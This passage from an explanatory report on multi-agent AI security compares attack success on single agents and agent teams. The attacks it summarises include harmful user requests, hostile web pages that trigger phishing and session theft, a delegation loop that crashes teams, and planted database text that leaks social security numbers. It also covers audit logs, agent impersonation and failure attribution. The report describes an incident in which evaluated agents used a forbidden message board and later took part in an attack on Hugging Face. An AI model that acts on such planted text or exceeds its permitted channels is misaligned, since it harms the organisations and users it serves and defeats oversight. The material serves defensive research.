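The trace-level factors also explain little of the difference in results. When the study covered four benchmarks, they appeared to do more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). That effect was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks (p = 0.332), and the factors had no significant effect on their own (p = 0.658). However, a high factor was still associated with lower performance on tasks that a single agent already did well.

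The figures don't measure security, because nobody attacked the systems in this study. A company could not conclude from them that a centralised invoice assistant is four times more secure than an independent one. Separate experiments are needed to measure how a team's topology affects its resistance to attack.

### When discussion lowers accuracy

Agents that discuss their answers can correct each other, but they can also talk each other out of being right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out when the harm outweighs the benefit. Let *a* be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and *b* the chance that it misleads an agent that is right. If a share *x* of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

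*x* + *a*(1 − *x*) − *bx*.

Discussion therefore lowers accuracy whenever *x* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, so a wrong agent is twice as likely to change its mind as a right one. The threshold is then 67%. If 80 out of 100 agents start out right, a round of discussion corrects 4 of the 20 wrong agents and misleads 8 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls to 76%, then to 73% after another round, and keeps moving towards 67%. If only 50 agents had started out right, one round would have raised accuracy to 55%. Discussion can therefore make a mostly correct group less accurate even when a wrong agent is more likely to be corrected than a right agent is to be misled.

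The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and do not depend on how many other agents are right. Real agents are probably influenced by how many others share an answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a puzzle in which the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate. An agent that had chosen that candidate changed its answer only 4% of the time when its four peers had chosen it too, but 63% of the time when it saw messages about other puzzles instead of its peers' messages.

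Debate can also make agreement among agents misleading, even when it hardly changes average accuracy. On 250 general-knowledge and reasoning questions, debate among five copies of the same model scored 57%, about the same as a vote among separate answers for similar spending. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. An operator who treats unanimity as a sign that a payment is safe would be wrong more often after a debate than after a vote among separate answers.

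Larger models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reach near-total agreement and rarely correct an error once it has spread, while small models remain more independent. It suggests that other agents are more likely to defer to larger models because their explanations are more persuasive. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, can also conform strongly, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

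If a check from outside the discussion blocks every change from a right answer to a wrong one, *b* falls to zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so discussion can no longer lower average accuracy. For the invoice assistant, an employee could do this check by calling the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived.

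## Are multi-agent systems easier to attack than single agents?

Multi-agent systems are often, but not always, easier to attack than single agents. In experiments comparing one agent with a team on the same job, using a team raised the attack success rate from 10% to 38% in one case and lowered it from 75% to 47% in another. The choice of model often mattered more than the number or arrangement of agents.

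### Four ways interaction can matter

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction between agents can bear on a failure:

- It can leave the failure unchanged, so that an attack works just as well on one agent as on a team.
- It can amplify a failure that one agent could also suffer, by making it more likely, more widespread, longer lasting or more harmful.
- It can create a failure that appears only in combination, like the split attack that Arif and colleagues tested, which needed both of its harmless-looking fragments.
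- The failure may be definable only between agents. Two agents can secretly coordinate their votes on a payment, but a single agent has nobody to collude with.

To tell the first three apart, researchers can remove the interaction and see whether the failure stays the same, shrinks or disappears. For collusion, they have to keep the agents and change how they relate, for example by cutting a link between them, because removing the other agents would also remove the collusion.

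Turning one agent into a team usually changes who can message whom, which permissions each agent has and what each agent remembers, all at once. Even if a good comparison finds a difference in security, it does not show which of these changes caused it.

### Harmful requests from a user

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests a single agent and 12 kinds of team on the same harmful requests. The attacker is the user, who openly asks for something harmful. The requests include 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 160 requests to write malware, and 44 desktop tasks such as forging an identity document. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned safety, so any refusals came from the model's training.

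Their main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. This table shows how often it completed the harmful task in full:

| Set-up | Browser | Code | Desktop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one step at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
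| Star with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The other four teams were versions of the four-specialist star and mesh in which agents could see more of their own or each other's past work. With these included, teams completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons.

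No arrangement was safest on every type of task. On browser tasks, adding one executor seemed to reduce harm slightly, while splitting the work among specialists increased it roughly threefold or more. On code tasks, every team was less safe than the single agent. The chain was the least safe, perhaps because its order of design, coding, review and testing matches ordinary engineering. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a request for malware therefore looks like a normal specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

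The desktop figures are less informative. The rise from 4.5% to 15.9% is from two tasks to seven, out of 44. GPT-4o working alone also completed only 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have failed at some harmful ones because it was not capable of doing them.

The more vulnerable teams did legitimate work at least as well as the single agent. On harmless browser tasks, the specialist stars succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the single agent. A company that compared designs only on usefulness could easily have picked one that was about three times as easy to misuse.

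### Who sees the whole request?

Hagag and colleagues think teams refuse less often because no agent judges the request as a whole. In their star, each specialist starts with a fresh context window containing only the orchestrator's instruction. An instruction to type some text into a particular box may not be plainly harmful, even when it is part of a request to write a phishing email. In the mesh, each agent can see the overall goal and refuse, which fits the low figure for browser tasks.

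This can only be part of the explanation, because the orchestrator sees the whole request. On browser tasks, the single agent refused at the planning stage 75% of the time, while orchestrators with specialists did so 40% to 45% of the time. The specialists' refusals changed little, at 2% to 5%. Most of the loss of protection therefore occurred at the orchestrator, the one agent that had all the information it needed. Its instructions are to look at the page and choose the next specialist, so it may have treated the request as a routing problem.

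The tests of shared memory also suggest that missing context is not the whole problem, because letting every agent see the others' actions and reasoning did not consistently reduce harm. In the browser star with four specialists, harmful completion was almost unchanged, at 33% with shared memory and 31% without. On code tasks, shared memory reduced harm in the mesh from 20.6% to 15.0% but increased it in the star.

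Specialists can catch some of what an orchestrator misses. On code tasks, specialists in the star refused 32% to 39% of requests after the work was handed to them, even though planning refusals had fallen from 84% to between 14% and 26%. The purpose of a line of code may be easier to recognize than that of a mouse click.

These results are evidence of what Yang and colleagues call amplification, because the single agent also completed some harmful tasks. They are weaker evidence about the effect of topology itself, because the designs also differed in the number of agents and in which agents saw the request. The star had an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and mesh had only four specialists.

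### Newer models and the same requests

Hagag and colleagues ran the browser tasks on five other models. This table compares the single agent with the least and most harmful of the 12 teams:

| Model | One agent | Least harmful team | Most harmful team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 11% | 41% |
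| Llama 70B | 27% | 26% | 45% |

The last column exaggerates the effect a little, because the highest of 12 results will tend to be above the average by luck alone. Luck could account for much of the difference with GPT-5.4, but not for a rise from 9% to 41% with Qwen3-VL.

GPT-5.4 also refused almost every request for malware. It completed none as a single agent or in any star, two out of 160 in the chain, and one in a version of the mesh. It was weaker on desktop tasks, where it completed five of the harmful ones (11.4%) as a single agent and seven (15.9%) with a single executor. Of the 12 teams, four completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, four completed the same number and four completed fewer, so there is no sign that teams are less safe in general.

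Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a software framework for testing multi-agent security, later ran the browser tasks on newer models:

| Model | One agent | Star | Mesh |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% |

Qwen3-235B's rise from 17% to 36% is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 31 percentage points. The other differences are too small to rely on. A single GPT-5.4 agent scored 0% on these tasks in the first study and 3% in the second, so a gap of a few points may only reflect variation between runs or judges. The researchers present the topology results as demonstrations of what ORBIT can do, not as general findings.

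Both comparisons cover only attacks by the user. Their results have some relevance to an employee who asks the company's invoice assistant to commit fraud, but little to a stranger who sends it a forged invoice. Neither comparison includes dedicated safety checks, which many real products have.

### Hostile web pages

A model that refuses a criminal user's requests can still be deceived by a fake website. Malla and Siby (2026) tested this in *From Monoliths to Swarms* with an attacker who controls only web content. They gave one agent a full set of tools, then divided the same tools among a team of seven: a dispatcher, a credential manager with sole access to saved passwords, and five specialists that could delegate to one another. The user's task, the model and the browser stayed the same.

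In the phishing attack, the user asks for help with an email, and a link in it leads to a fake Amazon sign-in page. In the session theft attack, a forum post offers a bogus fix for a checkout error, which sends the attacker the data that keeps the user logged in. Each figure below covers 36 trials, 12 with ordinary instructions, 12 with added security warnings and 12 with an extra planning step:

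| Model | Phishing, one agent | Phishing, team | Session theft, one agent | Session theft, team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

For three of the models, phishing nearly always worked on both the single agent and the team. GPT-5.4 was much more vulnerable as a team. With ordinary instructions, the single agent gave away the password in none of 12 trials, while the team gave it away in 11.

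In the team, one agent read the email, another visited the shop and asked for the Amazon password, and the credential manager supplied it. Keeping the passwords with a separate agent offered little protection, because that agent did not check which site would receive them and so became a confused deputy.

Session theft succeeded more often against teams than against single agents for three models, and less often for GPT-5.2. Malla and Siby read the logs of 26 failed attacks on the two GPT teams and found that in 22 of them, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. GPT-5.2's team was no better at recognizing the attack, and the same confusion would also stop legitimate work, so a low attack success rate is not always a sign of good security.

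The third attack, which Malla and Siby call the Telephone Loop, makes two agents delegate to each other. Web pages lead one agent to hand part of a task to a second, then lead the second to hand it back while the first is still waiting for an answer. The software that runs the agents cannot resolve this circular dependency, so the run crashes. The attack does not affect a single agent, because it has no other agent to delegate to.

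With ordinary instructions, this attack crashed the team in 100% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% with GPT-5.2 and 58% with GPT-5.4, an average of 80%. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which warned the user in 92% of all its trials. But without added security warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still told the first hostile site its role in the team every time, information an attacker might use in a less obvious attack.

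A single agent can crash too, but this kind of crash needs at least two agents. It may also depend on the software. Malla and Siby built their teams with CrewAI, a popular software kit that treats each delegation as a tool call that must receive a reply. Another kit might detect the circle and continue.

The threat model leaves out attackers who already control an agent, and the tests covered only one kind of team, a mesh. The user's requests also led the agents to hostile pages by telling them to follow the link in the email or look online for fixes, so the results show how agents react to such pages but not how often they would come across them.

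### Hostile text in a database

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants employees' social security numbers but has no permission to see them. The attacker plants text in a public part of the company's database. When a user with permission asks a routine question, the agent that searches the database may read the text, fetch the private numbers and help send them out.

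They compared four set-ups, from a database agent on its own to an orchestrator with four sub-agents. The table shows how many questions users would have to ask, on average, for each successful attack on a medium-sized database, so higher numbers are safer:

| Model | Database agent alone | Orchestrator and database agent | Orchestrator, database agent and email agent | The same with report and calendar agents |
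| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No successes | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 450 | No successes | No successes |

The attacker's goal depends on whether the set-up includes an email agent. Without one, the planted text is meant to get the private numbers copied into the public part of the database; with one, it is meant to get an email sent to the attacker. A change in results between the second and third set-ups could therefore come from the new goal rather than the new agent. For example, Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have learned to be wary of suspicious email addresses.

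Comparing set-ups with the same goal avoids this problem. Adding an orchestrator to the database agent made attacks on GPT-4.1 succeed about five times as often, and success rates also rose with both small and large databases. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly safer. Adding the report and calendar agents made little difference to the GPT-4.1 models and cut successful attacks on Gemini by more than half. There were too few successful attacks on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to tell much about the effect of either change.

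Adding agents therefore did not consistently increase risk. The attack also requires an attacker to get text into the database and a privileged user to ask a question that retrieves it. Naik and colleagues left open how an attacker would insert the text. They counted an attack as successful only if the targeted data reached the intended destination, so they may have missed partial leaks.

### Failures that exist only between agents

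In a team, it also matters which agents see which information. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive pieces of information, of which the task needed only three. A message or answer that contained any of the others counted as a leak. The paper tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old.

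Teams leaked less often than single agents in their final answers (27.2% of runs compared with 43.2%). But 68.8% of team runs contained a leak in the messages between agents, and 46.7% in shared memory. Overall, 68.9% of team runs had a leak in at least one of these three places.

El Yagoubi and colleagues say that only final answers allow a fair comparison of privacy, and on that measure the teams did better than single agents. The difference between 68.9% and 43.2% does not show that teams are less private, because a single agent cannot leak information through messages to other agents, even though it may hold all the same information in its context window. The comparison of final answers may not be exact either, because they designed 400 of the scenarios for single agents and the other 600 for teams.

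The internal leaks still matter. Suppose the email reader sends the contracts agent a supplier's full bank details when it needs only the supplier's name. Nobody outside the company has seen the details, but they are now in another context window and perhaps another log, where an attacker who takes over the contracts agent could find them. The study measures this exposure, not actual theft. Half of its scenarios had no attacker, so many of the leaks were careless sharing.

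Collusion is a clearer example of a failure that needs several agents, but it has been harder to produce than one might expect. In one of ORBIT's coding tests, a single compromised GPT-5.4 agent inserted a security flaw in 72% of runs, while two agents told to collude succeeded in 30%. In another test, agents assigned software tasks to developers, and some were told to favour their own group. Hagag and colleagues found no arrangement or model in which the colluding agents gained a measurable advantage over the honest ones. These are only two tests with fixed instructions, so they do not rule out more skilful collusion.

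### Does the model matter more than the architecture?

In ORBIT's browser tests, the choice of model affected the harmful completion rate more than any other single factor. With one agent and no added defences, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B. Switching from one agent to a star arrangement changed Qwen3-235B's rate by 19 percentage points. Hagag and colleagues caution that a comparison from one set of tasks does not establish a general ranking.

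Malla and Siby's results show a similar pattern. Among single agents, phishing success differed by 89 points between the most and least vulnerable models, while switching from one agent to a team changed it by at most 58 points for any model. For session theft, the figures were 69 and 52. But architecture had a large effect on some models, and the model most resistant to one attack was not the most resistant to another. GPT-5.4 working alone usually resisted phishing but gave up the session data in 58% of trials, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost exactly the reverse.

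A good security score for a single agent is weak evidence that a team of agents will be secure. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied hostile text planted in documents that models search. GPT-4o seemed cautious on a code-execution task when it worked alone, but adding orchestration increased the risk and reversed some of the patterns seen in single agents.

A team's good benchmark score also needs careful interpretation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that none of 949 planted attacks succeeded against teams running on GPT-5.5, even without added defences. It warns that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

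Which agent runs on which model can matter as much as which models are chosen. Naik and colleagues mixed their most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the sub-agents, an attack succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the hostile instruction when it reported back, so Claude could no longer recognise it. With the roles reversed, the attack never succeeded in four of six tests and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. If the company can afford its best model for only one part of the invoice assistant, these results suggest using it for the email reader rather than the orchestrator.

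## Why is it hard to show which agent did what, and on whose authority?

Suppose the invoice assistant pays €4,800 to a new account in March, and in late April the real supplier complains that the money never arrived. The bank confirms that the payments agent sent the transfer with a valid login, and the agent's log shows that the instruction to pay came from the orchestrator. But nothing in the logs connects the payment to a request from anyone at the company, so the auditor can tell which agent sent the money but not whether anyone authorised it.

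### The attribution gap

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They use the term "attribution gap" for cases where an agent has acted with valid credentials but nobody can trace the action to a task that a human authorised. They consider such an action more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate and passes every formal check.

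The gap is much smaller in ordinary accounting software, where an employee logs in and the program records each payment under that employee's name. In the invoice assistant, several agents stand between the finance director and the bank. Surapani and colleagues identify three problems that this creates:

- **Correlating events across agents.** The email reader, the records agent and the payments agent may keep separate logs in different formats. If two invoices from the same supplier are in progress at once, the auditor may be unable to tell which email led to which payment.
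- **Preserving the approved task.** If the orchestrator's message leaves out the finance director's limits, the payments agent's log contains nothing to compare the payment with.
- **Keeping every log for long enough.** A complaint in late April is no use if the software has already deleted the email reader's log, as Claude Code would by default.

Any one of these problems can prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion. If the company keeps every log for ten years but none includes the approved task, the auditor still can't determine on whose authority the agent acted.

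Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but the figure still suggests that the problem is common.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. If each agent signs the tasks it passes on, an auditor can prove whose key approved each handover. But a signature cannot prove that the finance director understood and intended this payment, because language models turned a general instruction into a specific transfer. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography will not fix this. The company would have to ask a person to confirm important payments, or formally prove that a payment must fall within the original instruction.

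### Patterns that no single dashboard shows

Some misconduct is visible only when someone looks at several agents together. Suppose the finance director lets the assistant pay up to €5,000 without further approval, and an attacker sends three forged invoices for €4,800 each. If the company runs three copies of the payments agent and each pays one invoice, each copy's dashboard shows one ordinary payment within the limit. The €14,400 loss appears only when someone adds up the payments.

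*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how dashboard design can make it even harder to show which agent did what. For example, each agent's tool calls may appear in a separate view, with no screen showing the combined sequence. Vague labels such as "updating records" also give an operator little information about what is changing or how risky the change is. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to generate about 1,700 candidate threats and had an expert review them, so their catalogue lists threats to check for but does not measure how often they occur.

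Permission checks have the same weakness if they examine one call at a time. An agent system might make fifty permitted lookups that together reveal something its task did not require. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism with seven requirements for controlling agents. The requirement to limit this kind of accumulation had the least support, with two families addressing it partially and the other eight not addressing it.

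An incident in July 2026 shows how large such a pattern can get. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026), an opinion article by an engineer at Capital One, summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. During an OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to use. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The traffic averages about 60 messages and files per agent, which might not stand out to someone watching a single agent. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

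### What an auditor needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the reconstruction of events from that evidence. Whether the company's April audit can succeed therefore depends on what its software recorded in March.

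They break auditability down into five dimensions, each matching a question that an auditor has to answer. The examples here apply them to the invoice assistant:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the bank but omits the amount. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a first attempt that a rule blocked before the agent tried again. |
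| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for approvals. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log lists the payments agent but not who gave it the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a sign. |

Checking a record against a policy rule has three possible results: the system complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always the third if the rule depends on a field that the relevant records leave out. A company could therefore log ten thousand payments in great detail and still be unable to say whether any of them had the required approval.

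Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show how far existing systems fall short. The scanner, which examines code without running it, reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

These findings are security weaknesses rather than missing log entries, so they are only indirect evidence of poor auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, which is plausible. The scanner placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. The projects also include research code such as Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a small town, so the total is weak evidence about commercial products.

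Their evidence that better records add little delay is more direct and comes from software called Aegis. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

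But Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, not the full chain of agents and people behind the call, which the auditor of the March payment lacks. The researchers developed both the scanner and Aegis, and they have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system.

### When the log itself is wrong

A detailed log can mislead an auditor if agents can lie about who they are. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested this on Connexin, a clinical research system they had built, which had passed all its own tests. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate network. All messages between agents went through a relay, which checked whether the sender was allowed to contact the recipient and recorded its decision in a ledger.

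They then assumed that an attacker had taken over one agent, the worker, and tried 12 attacks 100 times each. They repeated the attacks on an improved version that gave every agent a secret credential:

| What the worker tried to do | Successes, original version | Successes, improved version |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Bypass the relay or break its routing rules (five attacks) | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Impersonate the reviewer, another agent | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
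| Send a copy of an earlier valid request | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Read another component's messages | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Mark another component's messages as handled | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Read the audit ledger | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Connect to the internet | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Send a message without credentials | Not applicable | 0 of 100 |

The original version kept the agents apart, but its relay accepted whatever sender name a message contained. The ledger recorded all 100 forged messages as ordinary messages from the reviewer. When the worker marked another agent's messages as handled, so that no agent would process them, the ledger recorded a normal acknowledgement but not who had made it. Reading another agent's messages left no entry.

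An investigator relying on this ledger would have blamed the reviewer. The company might then have replaced the reviewer's model or rewritten its instructions, and left the worker running. Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest that a trusted but false log is arguably worse than no log, because it makes people confident in wrong conclusions.

The repair took only about 80 lines of code, added roughly 0.23 milliseconds per message and reduced the relay's throughput by 8% with 16 simultaneous senders. When the relay refused a request that carried the worker's credential, the ledger now showed the worker's real identity beside the name the worker had claimed.

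The experiment used scripted attacks, two agents, a single machine and no language models. The perfect success rates therefore show that a compromised agent could carry out these attacks, but not how often one would. The researchers also assumed that the relay was trustworthy.

No agent impersonated another in the case of the March payment. The orchestrator sent the task and the payments agent paid. With verified identities, the ledger would have recorded this accurately, but it still wouldn't have shown whether a person had authorised the payment.

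### What an adequate record contains

To answer that question, the record of a payment has to include the authority behind it and the information that led to it. Surapani and colleagues and Goli both list what such a record needs, and their lists largely agree. For the March payment, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Run identifier | Invoice run 0417, which began when an email arrived on 3 March |
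| Parent step | Step 9, the orchestrator's decision to delegate the payment |
| Verified caller | Orchestrator, confirmed by its own credential |
| Verified recipient | Payments agent, confirmed by its own credential |
| Delegated scope | Pay invoices that match a purchase order, up to €5,000, to accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone. Finance director approved this on 1 February, valid until 30 June |
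| Inputs | Purchase order 1182, and the supplier's account number, which the records agent changed at step 6 after the email reader's report at step 4 on an email from outside the company |
| Action | Transfer €4,800 to the account ending in 7731 |
| Outcome | The permission check passed the payment because it was under €5,000, and the bank accepted it |

The auditor can now trace the payment back to the finance director, who allowed payments only to accounts that an employee had confirmed by phone. The account number came from an outside email, and run 0417 contains no record of a phone call. The payment therefore went beyond what the director had approved, and the permission check missed this because it covered only the amount.

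Leaving out a single field could hide the problem. Without the delegated scope, the payment would look like a routine transfer for a real purchase order. The auditor would also need the inputs to know that the account number had changed that morning. Goli adds that the record should show the permissions in force at the time of the action, since the settings may have changed before an investigation begins.

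PROV-DM, a web standard for recording where things came from, already has a relation for one party acting on behalf of another, so companies do not have to invent a format for this. Following that relation from the payments agent to the orchestrator and then to the finance director gives the chain of delegation.

The inputs are the hardest field to fill in. Surapani and colleagues say that links between pieces of information take more resources to record and search than any other part of a log. These links can also be uncertain, because a model's output does not show which source a sentence came from. Software can match an account number that appears in both an email and a report, but a paraphrase or a judgement such as "the supplier has confirmed the change" may have no exact match.

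### Why a full trace does not prove cause

Even a complete trace shows only what each agent received and did, and in what order, not which input led to a given action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, also distinguishes between what influences an action and what justifies it. For example, a false entry in the supplier file can cause a payment, but it is not evidence that the company owed the money.

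Researchers have nevertheless tried having language models find the causes of failed runs by reading their traces. The model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, which researchers usually define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used set of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and its best method for identifying the step where the decisive error occurred was right only 14.2% of the time.

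The step that caused a failure is harder to identify than the agent responsible, because an agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for identifying the right agent.

Results have improved since then. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, compared their own method with ten earlier ones. This table shows how theirs did with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model:

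| Set of failed runs | Average steps per run | Right agent | Exact step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 9 | 68% | 55% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 52 | 62% | 29% |
| LongRCA | 156 | 52% | 24% |

No other method tested with this model found the exact step more often on any of the three sets. Accuracy was lower on longer runs, but LongRCA was also harder because the model did not receive the correct answer to the original task. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made little difference. The method found the exact step in 46.2% of all Who&When runs with that model, compared with 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash.

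An investigator could use such a tool to decide where to look first. About 36% of its guesses on LongRCA fell within five steps of the error, which is close in a run of 156 steps. But it would be a poor basis for assigning blame, because it has a 48% chance of naming the wrong agent.

Luo and colleagues also found that giving the model more of the trace can make it less accurate. Their method works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and distinctive details, such as numbers, that appear in more than one step. It gives the model these steps in detail and only a brief overview of the rest. When they gave GLM-5.3-Flash the full text of every step instead, accuracy on LongRCA fell from 23.6% to 19.3% and token use more than doubled. Recording how steps connect may therefore help an investigator more than recording every step at greater length.

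Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the record of a run cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They want investigators to restore the system to a point before the failure, change one thing and let it continue. For the March payment, the company could restore the system to just before the orchestrator delegated the task and add a sentence to the email reader's report saying that nobody had verified the new account. It would have to repeat the test several times, with and without the sentence, because a language model's choices vary from run to run. If the orchestrator ordered the payment as often with the sentence as without it, the missing sentence was probably not the cause.

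Who&When Pro, a newer set of failed runs, was built in a similar way. Its creators inserted an error into each of many successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes (*ReCast*, 2026). The recorded causes are more reliable than a reader's judgement, but inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes agents make by themselves.

Replaying a run accurately is hard because a saved state can omit something that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the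 researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

A company that only compared replays with each other would have missed this error. The test did not involve a language model. A vendor-hosted model adds another difficulty because the customer may be unable to make it repeat its earlier choices exactly.

Finding the decisive error may not settle who was responsible, either. A clearer report from the email reader, a more careful message from the orchestrator or a stricter permission check could each have prevented the March payment. Under the usual definition, the email reader made the decisive error because its mistake came first. But the company might reasonably decide that the permission check was the real failure and the cheapest to fix.

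### When only the text survives

Sometimes nobody has the logs, for example because someone pasted an agent team's report into an email and the original system is gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding evidence of authorship in the text. Each agent uses a secret key to slightly shift the probabilities of its next token. An auditor who holds all the keys can then measure which agent's pattern best fits each passage and where the writing switches from one agent to another.

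In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1, using only the wording, assigned no more than 32% correctly. Two existing methods of marking text scored between 74% and 83%, so a large part of the benefit comes from having any hidden mark at all.

Hidden marks showing which agent wrote what helped less with finding the cause of a failure. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, one method's success rate at naming the responsible agent dropped from 54% to 4%. With the hidden marks, it rose to 24%.

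The approach works only if every agent cooperates and the auditor has the full list of keys. Heavy rewriting wears the marks away, and the researchers did not test attackers who try to remove or forge them. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from which agent messaged which.

The marks would not have helped with the March payment. An agent can leave a mark only where it has a choice of words, and a bank transfer contains little more than an amount and an account number. If the orchestrator had rewritten the email reader's report in its own words, the new text would presumably have carried the orchestrator's mark, even though the false claim came from elsewhere.

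### What EU law requires

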